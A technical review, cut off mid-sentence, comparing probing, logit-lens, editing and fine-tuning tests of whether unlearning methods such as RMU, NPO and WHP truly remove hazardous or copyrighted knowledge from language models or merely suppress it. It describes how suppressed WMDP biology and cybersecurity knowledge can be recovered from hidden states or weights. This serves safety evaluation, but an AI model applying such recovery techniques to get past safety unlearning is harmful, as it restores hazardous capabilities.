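# Probing and Fine-Tuning Tests Compared on Unlearned Language Models

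## What unlearned models are and what a test of them must show

Machine unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it no longer shows some chosen knowledge but keeps the rest. Interest in it began with privacy law. The European Union's data protection regulation and California's consumer privacy act oblige companies to delete personal data on request, and a model may have memorised such data during training. Copyright is another motive, because models can reproduce passages of novels. More recently, researchers have tried to remove knowledge that could help somebody build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. In each case, the result is a model that fails to give certain answers. The practical question is whether the missing knowledge is gone if researchers search inside the model and find no trace of it.

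An unlearned model can give a wrong or empty answer for two reasons. The fact may have been removed from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that are adjusted in training and determine what the model computes. Or it may have been suppressed, meaning that the weights still carry it but some other change keeps it out of the output. Someone who only chats with the model can't tell which has happened. But someone who has the weights, or can fine-tune the model (train it further on a small set of examples), may be able to recover a suppressed fact without being given it, whereas a removed fact has to be supplied from outside. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that earlier work used "unlearning" for both outcomes. Under their strict standard for removal, nobody should be able to work out from the weights, for example,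 whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949.

Researchers describe unlearning with two datasets. The forget set holds the content the model should lose, and the retain set holds the content it should keep. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) state the usual ideal in *Negative Preference Optimization*. The unlearned model should behave like a retrained model, meaning one trained from scratch on only the retain set $D_R = D \setminus D_F$, where $D$ is all the training data and $D_F$ is the forget set.

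Such a retrained model would still give fluent answers about a novelist missing from its training data, but they would be guesses, and its score on a multiple-choice quiz would be about chance. A model that scores far below chance on the forgotten material is therefore further from the ideal than one that guesses, because choosing wrong answers so reliably requires some information about the right ones.

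Hardly anyone has the computing power to produce the retrained model itself. In *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) put the original training of Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, at more than 184,000 hours of processor time, and their own unlearning of it at about one. The faster methods only approximate retraining, and the natural way to judge them is to compare the unlearned model's behaviour with the retrained model's. But a model can match the retrained model on every question anyone has put to it and still have the facts in its weights.

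### Layers and hidden states

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. In Zephyr-7B, the open model used in many of the experiments on hazardous knowledge, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Each layer combines the vector with those of the preceding tokens, uses its own weights to compute a correction, and adds the correction to the vector. The vector after a given layer is the token's hidden state at that layer. An output layer converts the final hidden state into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and a fixed formula turns the logits into probabilities.

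For the prompt "The capital of France is", the hidden states at "is" in the lowest layers mostly reflect that word and its neighbours. Higher layers add information that favours "Paris", and the output layer gives "Paris" a high logit.

Knowledge can thus be in two places, the weights and the hidden states, and nearly every dispute about unlearned models concerns the difference between them. The weights stay the same for all prompts. Hidden states exist only while the model processes a particular text, and contain only what the weights produced for that text. If an unlearning method disrupts the hidden states whenever the unlearned topic comes up, the weights that would have supplied the fact may remain intact but unused. Inspecting only the hidden states could then find no trace of knowledge that the weights still contain in full.

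### The test beds

Most of the experiments use four collections of material. Eldan and Russinovich, both at Microsoft, chose the Harry Potter novels. They used the chat version of Llama-2-7B, and their forget set combined the books (2.1 million tokens) with about a million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries. Researchers usually call the resulting model WHP, after the paper's title. The subject is convenient because it is harmless and anyone can check the answers. But people discuss Harry Potter all over the internet, nobody outside Meta knows what Llama-2 learned from which texts, and no version of Llama-2 trained without the books exists for comparison. Eldan and Russinovich judged their model by its replies to prompts and conceded that this "could potentially be blind to more adversarial means of extracting information". They put the model online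 and invited others to try such methods.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. For *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) had specialists write 3,668 questions with four choices each, so a model with no knowledge scores about 25%. The questions cover precursors to the most dangerous knowledge, its components and closely related topics, but not that knowledge itself, and experts removed whatever still looked sensitive. There are 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. Li and colleagues did not unlearn the chemistry knowledge, because they doubted that the gain in safety outweighed the loss of general ability. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024), the main comparison of methods and tests on WMDP, also uses only biology and cybersecurity.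 To check whether a model has kept its other knowledge, researchers usually add MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

The methods never train on the WMDP questions. Their forget sets are research papers for biology and passages from GitHub for cybersecurity, which are assumed to be roughly where the model got the knowledge. *SHRED* (2026) checked this assumption by searching the forget texts for keywords from each correct answer. At least one keyword appeared in the corpus for 92.9% of the biology answers but only 46.1% of the cybersecurity answers, and many of the matches were accidental. The forget set therefore only approximates what the questions test, and a WMDP score can stay high after unlearning because the model learned the answers from different text.

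*TOFU*, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024), avoids that uncertainty by using made-up facts. The language model GPT-4 wrote profiles of 200 invented authors, with 20 question-answer pairs for each. Because these people do not appear in any model's original training data, the experimenter first has to fine-tune the model on the profiles. Five rounds of fine-tuning raised the word overlap between Llama-2-7B's replies and the right answers from 0.36 to 0.98. The task is then to unlearn 2, 10 or 20 of the authors and keep the others.

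Because the facts enter the model at a known point, anyone can also make a never-trained baseline, a model with no training on the forgotten authors, by fine-tuning a fresh copy on the retain set alone. TOFU's main score depends on this baseline. For every forgotten question, Maini and colleagues compute the probability the model gives to some wrong answers relative to a reworded right one. They then test statistically whether the unlearned model and the baseline have the same distribution of these ratios. The comparison is good but covers only outputs. A paper from December 2025, *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners*, calls TOFU the de facto testbed for the field. TOFU's weakness is that a model may store facts from a few rounds of fine-tuning differently from facts it saw thousands of times in pretraining, and Deeb and Roger suspect that the fine-tuned facts are easier to unlearn permanently.

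*MUSE* (2024), short for Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation, falls between tests on invented material and tests on real material. Its news part consists of BBC articles from after August 2023, divided at random into a forget set, a retain set and a holdout set. Llama-2-7B came out in July 2023, before these articles, so the experimenter again controls when the model learns them. The holdout articles are kept out of training and serve as a control. The other part again uses the Harry Potter books, with pages from a fan wiki as the retain set. For both parts, *MUSE* provides the original wording, to test whether the model still recites it, and question-answer pairs, to test whether it still has the content. WMDP and MUSE are both still in use; *UnlearningSoup* (September 2026) reports results on both.

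### How the methods change a model

The simplest idea is to reverse training. In ordinary training a loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and each step moves the weights so as to lower it. Gradient ascent moves them the other way on the forget set. Writing $\pi_\theta(y|x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, gradient ascent minimises

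$$L_{GA} = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}[\log \pi_\theta(y|x)].$$

This quantity has no lower limit. Zhang and colleagues show with a small classifier that an example keeps changing the weights just as strongly after the model has stopped predicting the right answer. On TOFU, a model under gradient ascent quickly loses its general ability and its replies turn to gibberish. Gradient difference reduces this damage by adding the ordinary loss on the retain set, which gives $-L(D_F) + \alpha L(D_R)$, where the constant $\alpha$ sets the weight of the retain loss. Even so, Maini and colleagues saw gibberish after as few as two rounds with methods that used retain data. A low score on questions about the forgotten material therefore means little without the scores on everything else, because a broken model would also fail those questions.

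Eldan and Russinovich had another objection to reversed training. If a passage reads "Hello. My name is" and the next word is "Harry", lowering the probability of "Harry" damages the model's grasp of how people introduce themselves without making it forget the books. And after "Harry Potter's two best friends are", a model trained away from "Ron" will predict "Hermione" instead. They therefore tried to replace the training target at every token with the word that a model without the books would have predicted.

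To find these words they combined two devices. GPT-4 compiled a dictionary of about 1,500 names and expressions peculiar to the books, each with an ordinary substitute, so that "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" became "Skyball". The original model processed the text with the substitutes in place, and its predictions showed how the story might continue for someone who had never heard of Hogwarts. The second device was a reinforced model, a copy of the original with extra training on the books. Any token whose logit rises in this copy is probably specific to Harry Potter, so the method subtracts the rise:

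$$v_{generic} = v_{baseline} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{reinforced} - v_{baseline}).$$

Each $v$ is a list of logits, one per token in the vocabulary, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so that only increases count. In the full procedure, $v_{baseline}$ comes from the text with the substitutes. The token with the highest entry in $v_{generic}$ becomes the label, and the last step fine-tunes the original model for about 150 updates to predict these labels from the *unaltered* text of the novels. WHP learns to continue a passage about Harry Potter as if it were about anyone. Its creators describe the aim as breaking the link between "Harry Potter" and "magic". The training works entirely through the predicted words, which leaves open whether the link breaks in the weights or only on the way to the output.

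Negative preference optimisation, NPO, is gradient ascent with a brake. Zhang and colleagues compare the current probability of a forget-set answer with the probability that the original model $\pi_{ref}$ gave it. Call the ratio $r = \pi_\theta(y|x)/\pi_{ref}(y|x)$. The loss is

$$L_{NPO} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

with $\beta$ a positive constant. If one works out the gradient, it equals that of gradient ascent times a weight, $2r^\beta/(1+r^\beta)$. At the start $r = 1$ and the weight is 1, so the two methods begin identically. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that has become a hundred times less probable than before has a weight of about 0.02, and the training leaves it nearly alone. As $\beta$ shrinks toward zero the brake disappears and gradient ascent returns. For a simple logistic model Zhang and colleagues prove that under gradient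 ascent the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps, and under NPO only with its logarithm. In practice researchers add a retain loss here as well. On TOFU the combination gave fluent sentences of the right form with the wrong facts in them, which is close to how a retrained model would answer. But the brake depends on output probability alone. Once the answer has become improbable the pressure stops, whatever is left inside.

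Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, the method that Li and colleagues published with WMDP, leaves the output out of its loss and works on hidden states. The experimenter picks one layer $\ell$ and draws a random vector $u$, which stays fixed from then on. Writing $h_\theta(x)$ for a hidden state at layer $\ell$ in the model under training and $h_0(x)$ for the same hidden state in the original model, the loss is

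$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_F}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_R}\,\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_0(x) \rVert^2.$$

The left-hand term is the forget loss, which falls as the hidden states on hazardous text approach $c\,u$, the random vector $u$ multiplied by a constant $c$. The right-hand term is the retain loss, which falls as the hidden states on ordinary text approach their values before unlearning. Li and colleagues used WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as the ordinary text because retain texts on subjects close to the hazardous ones tended to reteach the model what it had just lost.

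*On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (Dang, Pham and colleagues, 2024) explains why this lowers scores. If almost every token of a hazardous text reaches the upper layers as the same meaningless vector, those layers have little with which to distinguish one question from another. The logits become partly random, the model's confidence in any token drops, and it gives wrong or nonsensical answers. The paper also reports that RMU works best in the lower layers and is less effective in the middle and upper layers, where hidden states are often already longer than $c\,u$.

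RMU also updates the weights of only three layers, $\ell$ and the two below it, so all the layers above keep exactly the weights they had, along with any facts in them. Li and colleagues recognized this, writing that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They had in mind a closed service whose owner can apply unlearning just before putting a model online, and they did not claim that the unlearning would survive later fine-tuning by someone with the weights.

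Refusal training makes no claim to erase anything, which is why it is a useful comparison. The usual technique is direct preference optimisation, DPO, which learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt, a preferred one $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$:

$$L_{DPO} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

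Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred reply becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. NPO is DPO without the preferred reply. Łucki and colleagues had GPT-4 turn the WMDP documents into questions. For hazardous topics, they used one of 80 refusals as the preferred reply and the correct answer as the rejected one, and for harmless topics they swapped the two. They used the RMU model released by the method's developers but trained the NPO model themselves, using the answers to the same hazardous questions as negative examples.

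A model trained to refuse questions is understood to still contain the information needed to answer them, so the DPO model is a clear case of suppression. If answers can be recovered from an unlearned model as easily as from the DPO model, unlearning has achieved little more than refusal training would have. To keep the comparison fair, Łucki and colleagues scored every model by which of the letters A to D it assigned the highest probability, so that a written refusal would not be counted as missing knowledge.

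### Kinds of test and a common scale

Reading tests run the unlearned model on questions and try to extract the answers from its hidden states, for instance with a linear probe (a simple trained classifier) or the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate hidden state. Editing tests change the hidden states or some of the weights without training, for instance by deleting one direction from the hidden states as the model runs, and then score the answers the model outputs. Fine-tuning tests train the unlearned model briefly and measure whether the lost knowledge returns.

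A positive result from any of these tests is evidence that the model kept the knowledge only if the test did not supply it. A classifier can pick up patterns in the questions, and fine-tuning can teach the model the answers. The cleanest control is to run the same test on a model that was never trained on the material. This is easy with TOFU, because the authors it asks about are fictional, but not with WMDP, because no copy of Zephyr exists that learned everything except the hazardous biology. Experimenters using WMDP have to use training texts that do not contain the answers instead.

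Łucki and colleagues set a demanding criterion for safety. They count unlearning as failed if at least one method recovers substantial accuracy, either without changing the weights or by training on data that has little or nothing to do with the lost knowledge. They are right to treat one sound recovery as proof that the knowledge was not removed. Failed attempts can't prove removal, because the next one may work.

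Scores from different models and quizzes need a common scale before anyone can compare them. The recovered share gives the part of the lost score that a test brings back:

$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{\text{score after the test} - \text{unlearned score}}{\text{original score} - \text{unlearned score}}.$$

Suppose a model has learned facts about an invented island and gets 80% on a four-choice quiz about its rivers and towns. After unlearning, it gets 30%. After brief fine-tuning on other facts about the island, it gets 65%. It has regained 35 of the 50 points it lost, so the recovered share is 70%. Now suppose a model that never learned about the island rises from 25% to 35% after the same fine-tuning. Then up to 10 of the 35 points may come from the test itself, through hints in the fine-tuning facts or practice with the format, and only the other 25 are evidence of suppression.

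The share varies more by chance when unlearning has lowered the score only a little. In Li and colleagues' experiments, RMU lowered Zephyr's score by 32.5 points in biology but by only 15.8 in cybersecurity, so a chance fluctuation of three points changes the share by about 9 percentage points in biology and 19 in cybersecurity. Łucki and colleagues present their biology results first for this reason.

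Deeb and Roger report a different quantity under a similar name. Their "recovery rate" divides the unlearned model's accuracy after fine-tuning by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. If the original island model reached 84% after this fine-tuning, the rate would be 65/84, or 77%. An advantage of this measure is that both models get the same training. However, a model with nothing left to recover would still get 25% accuracy by guessing, which gives a recovery rate of 25/84, or 30%, rather than zero.

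## Reading answers from hidden states

Researchers use three tools, called readers, to extract answers from an unlearned model's hidden states: the linear probe, the logit lens and the generative probe. They differ mainly in how much training they need. More training lets a reader extract more, but it also makes the reader more likely to learn answers from its own training data.

### Linear probes

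A linear probe is a classifier with a single layer of weights. To build one for a four-choice quiz, the experimenter gives the unlearned model each question with its options and keeps one vector per question, usually the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. A token's hidden state draws only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token can reflect the question and all four options together. If $h_\ell(x)$ is this vector at layer $\ell$ for question $x$, the probe computes

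$$p(x) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(U h_\ell(x) + b\big).$$

For Zephyr, $U$ is a grid of 4 × 4,096 weights, one row per option, and $b$ holds four constants. Softmax is the fixed formula that turns scores into probabilities. The experimenter adjusts $U$ and $b$ on questions with known answers while keeping the model frozen, then measures the probe's accuracy on other questions. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

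The probe has to be scored on questions it wasn't trained on. With 4,096 numbers per question and only a few hundred training questions, a linear classifier can nearly always fit every training answer, even if the letters were assigned at random. Such a fit is useless on new questions, because knowing that one answer was C doesn't help predict the next. To do well on new questions, the probe needs a signal in the hidden states that means "C is right" whatever the subject, and only the model can have produced that signal. The probe can still gain a little from shortcuts. For instance, quiz writers tend to make the right option longer or more carefully qualified, and hidden states can reflect that, so a score a few points above 25% doesn't necessarily show knowledge.

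A score far above chance is good evidence that the model worked out the answer while processing the question, and therefore that its weights still contain the fact. A score near chance is much weaker evidence that the fact is gone. The answer may be present in a form that no weighted sum can read, or there may be too few training questions for the probe to find the right weights. The model may also represent the fact without having matched it to a letter. Suppose the hidden state at some layer represents 1948 as the year the World Health Organization was founded, and the original model would compare this with the options a few layers later. If unlearning disrupts that comparison, a probe for letters will score near chance even though the hidden state still represents the year.

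Li and colleagues used a linear probe in 2024 to check their own method, RMU. They trained a four-way probe on half of the WMDP questions in biology and cybersecurity, scored it on the other half, and did this for every layer. Across both subjects and all the model sizes they probed, accuracy was only slightly better than chance, and they concluded that linear probes cannot extract the unlearned information. (Other researchers have trained linear probes on WHP, the Harry Potter model.)

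Random guessing on half of the biology questions, about 636, gives a score with a standard error of 1.7 points, so the best of Zephyr's 32 layers could easily reach 28% by luck. The models' own answers also remain somewhat above the 25% expected by chance after RMU. Zephyr scores 31.2% in biology and 28.2% in cybersecurity, and two larger open models that Li and colleagues treated in the same way, Yi-34B and Mixtral-8x7B, score 30.7% and 34.0% in biology. Probe scores "slightly better than chance" in the last layers are therefore unsurprising and don't indicate hidden knowledge beyond what the models already show in their answers.

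The probe result is credible evidence about hidden states but weak evidence about the weights, because RMU retrains only three layers. A probe below those layers would score the same as it does on the original model. RMU makes the hidden states of hazardous questions nearly alike above those layers, so a probe there would score near chance whether or not the upper layers' weights still held the facts.

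*Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that leaves the model's weights unchanged. When a classifier flags a prompt as hazardous, the system adds noise to the prompt's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens at the input to the first layer. With this method, Zephyr scores 24.7% on WMDP biology and keeps its full 58.9% on MMLU. If a probe found no answers in the hidden states that follow from a corrupted prompt, that result would be correct for those hidden states, but the weights would still be those of the original model. Li and colleagues found a hint of this gap between hidden states and weights. They unlearned a model with an early version of their method, then fine-tuned it on the cybersecurity forget set, and its score recovered, though the texts may have retaught some of the answers.

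### The logit lens

The logit lens needs no training at all. The experimenter takes the hidden state at an intermediate layer and passes it directly to the model's own output layer, skipping the layers in between. If $W$ is the output layer's grid of weights, with one row for each token in the vocabulary, the lens computes

$$z = W\,\mathrm{norm}\big(h_\ell(x)\big),$$

where norm is the rescaling that the model always applies just before its output layer. The result is a list of logits, one per token, as if the model had stopped at layer $\ell$ and answered. For a four-choice quiz, the experimenter reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and compares the logits of A, B, C and D. With an open prompt such as "The capital of France is", the lens shows at which layer "Paris" moves to the top of the list.

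The lens is not trained on the quiz, so it cannot learn the answers from it. If an unlearned model gets 30% at its output but the lens gets 60% at layer 20, the layers up to that point still retrieve many of the answers and later layers discard or override them, which is a clear case of suppression. Minor precautions are still needed because the questions may contain shortcuts, and the best result from 32 layers may be partly luck. Łucki and colleagues applied the lens to the models unlearned on WMDP.

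A negative result from the lens is the weakest evidence any of the readers can give. Training fits the output layer only to the final hidden states. Intermediate layers may carry the same information along different directions, in which case the output layer produces nonsense even for a model that has not undergone unlearning. The lens's failure on the unlearned model is therefore informative only if the lens succeeds on the original model at the same layer.

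The best linear probe must do at least as well as the lens, because the lens is itself a linear classifier. For four options, the lens takes the dot product of the hidden state with each of the four rows of $W$ that belong to the letters, and picks the letter with the highest score. The rescaling doesn't change this. It multiplies the entries by fixed factors, which can be folded into the weights, and divides the whole vector by one positive number, which preserves the order of the scores.

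A probe can recover answers that the lens misses. Suppose a hidden state has only two entries, $(a, b)$, and each quiz question has two options. The output layer gives option A the score $a$ and option B the score $-a$. Suppose also that unlearning has driven $a$ to zero on every forgotten question, while $b$ is still $+1$ when A is right and $-1$ when B is right. The lens then scores both options zero, so it does no better than chance. A probe that puts all its weight on $b$ gets every question right.

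The lens's choice among four letters depends on only three differences between rows of $W$. Zephyr's hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, so they can change along 4,093 independent directions without affecting that choice. *Erased, but Not Gone* (Yong, Ong and Chan, 2026) gives a short proof of the same idea for classifiers in general. The proof starts with a model retrained without the forget set and a vector that the model's output layer maps to zero. Adding this vector to the hidden state of every forget-set example changes no outputs, but a linear reader can detect the shift.

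The comparison so far assumes the best possible probe. A probe trained in practice may do worse than the lens, because the experimenter has to fit its weights in 4,096 dimensions from a few hundred examples, while the lens uses weights that the model's developers fitted on an enormous amount of text. One remedy is to start with the model's own output layer and train from there, as the generative probe does.

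### Generative probes

A generative probe is a complete output layer for an intermediate layer, trained so that the model can write out answers from there. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, built one for each layer of a range of unlearned models. (Their paper, from September 2026, also has a theorem on how outputs can hide what hidden states contain and a training method meant to prevent it.) Each probe $W_\ell$ starts as a copy of the unlearned model's output layer. The experimenters then train it on questions $q$ with their true answers $a$ from the forget set, and minimise

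$$\mathbb{E}_{(q,a)}\Big[-\sum_t \log P_{W_\ell}\big(a_t \mid h_\ell(q, a_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Here $a_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, and $h_\ell(q, a_{<t})$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ after the model has processed the question and the answer tokens before $a_t$. Only the answer's tokens count toward the loss. At test time, the model processes only the question, and the trained probe predicts the first answer token from the hidden state at the last token. The model then processes the question again with that token appended, and the probe predicts the next one from the hidden state at the new last token. This repeats until the answer is complete.

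Reisizadeh and colleagues trained probes on 80% of the question-answer pairs from each of three benchmarks and scored them on the other 20%. On TOFU, they used a Llama model with one billion parameters and a forget set of 20 authors, and a separate language model judged whether each reply implied the true answer. On the news part of MUSE, they used Llama-2-7B and two tasks, continuing a BBC article word for word and answering questions about the news with a keyword. On WMDP, they asked Zephyr the biology questions without the multiple-choice options, and a language model graded in four steps how much hazardous content each reply contained.

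On TOFU, the probes recovered more correct answers from the hidden states of almost every unlearned model than the model itself gave. On the MUSE articles, NPO and two methods designed to make unlearning more robust had reduced word-for-word recitation in the output from 56.3 to nearly zero on a 100-point overlap scale, but the probes still recovered a significant amount of the wording at several layers. On the MUSE questions, probes in the last layers scored higher than the models' own output for every method.

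One question from the set asks what year the British comedian Paul O'Grady hosted the stag party of Elton John and David Furnish. The right answer is 2005. The model unlearned with NPO answered 2004. The model unlearned with SimNPO, a simplified NPO that drops the comparison with the original model, answered 2000. Probes at layer 28, three layers before the end, gave 2005 for both models.

The most surprising result is on WMDP, where the probes reverse a ranking. On the usual multiple-choice questions, RMU looks by far the best of these methods, scoring 31.2% against 41.6% for SimNPO and 42.5% for NPO, in figures Reisizadeh and colleagues took from their earlier work. When the probes generated free-form answers, RMU leaked substantially more than the other two. NPO, SimNPO and gradient difference scored near zero at their own outputs, but the probes still recovered a good deal of content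 from them. The same family of models had passed Li and colleagues' linear probe in 2024 but failed a more powerful probe in September 2026.

Reisizadeh and colleagues attribute the difference to the task. To fail a multiple-choice question, a model only needs to mix up the ranking of four tokens at one position, and the content of the answer can survive that. This is plausible and fits the earlier example of a model that has the year but has not matched it to a letter. They also call their probe a strictly stronger measure of leakage than a classifier. A full output layer can in principle do whatever a four-letter probe can, because it has rows for the four letters, but they did not run the two probes on the same task. Their probe had no options to choose from, was trained on 80% of the questions where Li and colleagues used half, and was scored by a grader that gives partial credit. Any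 of these changes could have raised the score. Multiple-choice scores and written answers also disagree when no probe is involved. After direction ablation on two RMU-type models, *probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* found sound written reasoning for only 40 to 47% of the answers that changed.

Another possibility is that part of what the probes wrote came from the probes.

### What a probe can learn by itself

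A four-way linear probe on Zephyr has 16,388 parameters. A generative probe on the same model has about 131 million, because it needs 4,096 weights for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. Reisizadeh and colleagues call their generative probe lightweight, which is fair compared with a model of seven billion weights, but a probe that size can store many of the forget-set facts it is trained on.

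Keeping 20% of the pairs for scoring is a safeguard only if they are unrelated to the other 80%, and on TOFU they are closely related. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe splitting the 400 question-answer pairs rather than the 20 authors, so a typical author has about 16 questions in the training part and four in the scoring part. For example, an invented novelist might have grown up in a lighthouse and write about the sea. From the training pairs, the probe learns to produce "lighthouse" and "sea" whenever the hidden state reflects her name. It can then answer a scoring question about where her first novel takes place with "in a lighthouse by the sea", which is close enough for the judge. The unlearned model has contributed only the information that the question is about her, which was already in the question.

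Something similar could happen on WMDP, where many questions concern the same few subjects and a grader can give partial credit for the right vocabulary. The stag party example raises a different doubt, because a model that had never seen the BBC article could well answer 2005, with or without a probe. Newspapers everywhere reported that Elton John and David Furnish entered a civil partnership in December 2005.

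The scores are also less precise than they may look from the curves, because they are computed on only a fifth of the pairs, which is 80 of 400 questions on TOFU and 20 of 100 on each MUSE task. Before unlearning, the small Llama model's answers implied the truth for only 26.7% of the TOFU questions. NPO lowered this to 18.6%, RMU to 17.4% and SimNPO to 15.6%. SimNPO therefore lowered the output score by about 11 points, and one question out of 80 is worth 1.25 points, or 11% of that drop.

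A never-trained baseline would settle these doubts. Here, that would be the same kind of probe trained on the same pairs, but with the hidden states of a model that never saw the forget set. Reisizadeh and colleagues describe no such baseline. Their comparisons are with the original model before unlearning and with each model's own output.

An image experiment that Yong and colleagues published in June 2026 shows how much this can matter. They took a network that sorts small pictures into ten classes and made it unlearn one class, aeroplanes. Images are well suited to this test because retraining such a network from scratch without the aeroplanes takes little compute. They then froze each network and trained a new linear layer on its last hidden state, using labels for all ten classes, including aeroplanes. They scored this probe on the same aeroplane pictures it had trained on.

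The table gives the results for five of the seven unlearning methods. Its last column is worked out from their figures as

$$\frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{retrained model's probe accuracy}}{\text{original model's probe accuracy} - \text{retrained model's probe accuracy}},$$

which is the counterpart of the recovered share with the never-trained baseline as its zero.

| Network | Own accuracy on aeroplanes | Probe accuracy on aeroplanes | Probe accuracy on other classes | Share above baseline |
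|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.65% | 98.20% | 98.11% | 100% |
| Retrained without aeroplanes | 0% | 45.14% | 98.26% | 0% |
| SCRUB | 0% | 46.02% | 98.08% | 2% |
| UNSIR | 0% | 54.18% | 23.91% | 17% |
| SSD | 0% | 70.24% | 97.37% | 47% |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 74.68% | 97.45% | 56% |
| POUR-P | 0% | 83.38% | 98.10% | 72% |

The network was retrained for this task without any pictures of aeroplanes, and it never answered "aeroplane". A probe on its hidden states still recognised 45% of aeroplanes, an ability that arose when the probe was trained. Presumably the features the network had learned for birds and ships, and from its initial training on another picture collection, are good enough for a new linear layer to distinguish many aeroplanes.

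SCRUB trains a copy of the network to disagree with the original on the forget set and agree with it on everything else. Its probe accuracy is 46%, while its output accuracy is zero. Measured from the retrained network, SCRUB kept 2% of what the original had, which may well be nothing. Measured from the 10% that guessing among ten classes would give, it would seem to have kept 41%. The retrained baseline also makes the case against POUR-P, Amnesiac and SSD much stronger, because their probes scored 25 to 38 points more than retraining can account for. UNSIR's fairly low figure is no achievement, since the column for the other classes shows that the method wrecked the whole network.

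An unlearned network can match the baseline's probe accuracy and still have different hidden states. Yong and colleagues compared hidden states using a similarity index that is 1 for identical geometry. On the aeroplanes, ten networks retrained without that class from different random starts had an average similarity to each other of about 0.80. SCRUB's similarity to them was 0.52, well outside the range of ordinary variation, although a linear probe got no more out of its hidden states than out of theirs. Probe accuracy was also a poor guide to relearning. When Yong and colleagues retrained the unlearned networks on five aeroplane pictures, Amnesiac, which had a probe accuracy of 75%, failed to recover in any of three runs.

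### The baseline in language models

For language models, a natural baseline is to ask about events after the training data ends. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) did this with OLMo 2, a family of models whose training texts are public. Its linear probes read whether the model's answer is correct, rather than the answer itself. On facts from web pages in the training data, the probes scored 83.3 for the model with 7 billion weights and 78.3 for the one with 32 billion. On news from after the cutoff, they scored 60.9 and 50.6.

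A sensible baseline for such a probe is therefore around 61 for the smaller model and 51 for the larger, but it varies. Across all the model sizes, question sources and prompt styles that Ye and colleagues tried, scores ranged from 49 to 70 on unseen material and from 69 to 86 on seen material, so a score of 70 could come from either. The comparison is imperfect because the seen and unseen questions differ. Ye and colleagues also dropped every unseen question that any of their models answered correctly even once, to rule out earlier knowledge, which left an unusually hard set. These experiments involved no unlearning, but they show that a baseline taken from another question set or prompt can be off by 20 points. An unlearned model and its never-trained counterpart therefore need to be tested on the same questions in the same form.

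Reisizadeh and colleagues' findings depend on the missing baseline to different degrees. The finding that a probe beats the model's own output depends on it entirely. In the image experiment, the retrained network showed the same pattern, with 0% at the output and 45% for the probe, even though it had never been trained on the forgotten data. Most of the TOFU result is this same gap between probe and output.

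Continuing news articles word for word is a better test of what the model itself has stored. Training on some articles can teach a probe the BBC's style but hardly the exact wording of other articles, so long stretches of correct text would have to come from the model. However, any fluent continuation shares some words with the true one, and measuring that overlap requires a model that never saw the articles.

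The reversal between RMU and NPO on WMDP also holds in part. Every probe trained on the same pairs, so what it could learn from them should be similar for all the methods and would not explain a large difference between two of them. The obvious explanation is that RMU leaves more of the knowledge accessible. Another is that NPO, unlike RMU, may have made the hidden states encode the questions less clearly, which would keep a probe from using facts it learned in training. At the lowest layers, a difference is also expected because RMU leaves them unchanged, so a probe there must leak as much as it would on the original model, whereas NPO normally retrains all the layers. The comparison is therefore informative only from RMU's three retrained layers upward.

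Better controls would take little extra work on two of the three benchmarks. TOFU's main score already requires a model that was never trained on the data to be forgotten, and the experimenter can also split the probe's training and test data by author, so that nothing the probe learns about one author helps with another. On MUSE, a probe trained and scored on the holdout articles would measure how well a probe can do from style and general knowledge alone.

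WMDP is harder to assess because it has no never-trained model to serve as a baseline. Dividing the questions by subject would help there as well. The same probe at the model's lowest layers gives a rough substitute for the baseline, since the hidden states there contain little beyond the words of the prompt. This estimate tends to be too low because those hidden states have not yet combined the words into a question that the probe could match with what it has learned.

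## Recovering answers by editing a model without training it

A trained probe can learn answers from its training questions. An experimenter can avoid this by deleting or adding something inside the unlearned model, without any training, and then giving it the quiz as usual. If the edit contains no answers and the score still rises well above chance, the answers came from the model's weights.

### Direction ablation

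Direction ablation deletes one direction from the hidden states while the model runs. To find the direction, the experimenter gives the same prompts about the forgotten subject to the unlearned model and the original, and averages the hidden states at one layer separately for each model. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is the direction $d$:

$$d = \frac{\bar h_{unlearned} - \bar h_{original}}{\lVert \bar h_{unlearned} - \bar h_{original} \rVert}.$$

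The experimenter then runs the unlearned model on the quiz and replaces each hidden state $h$ with

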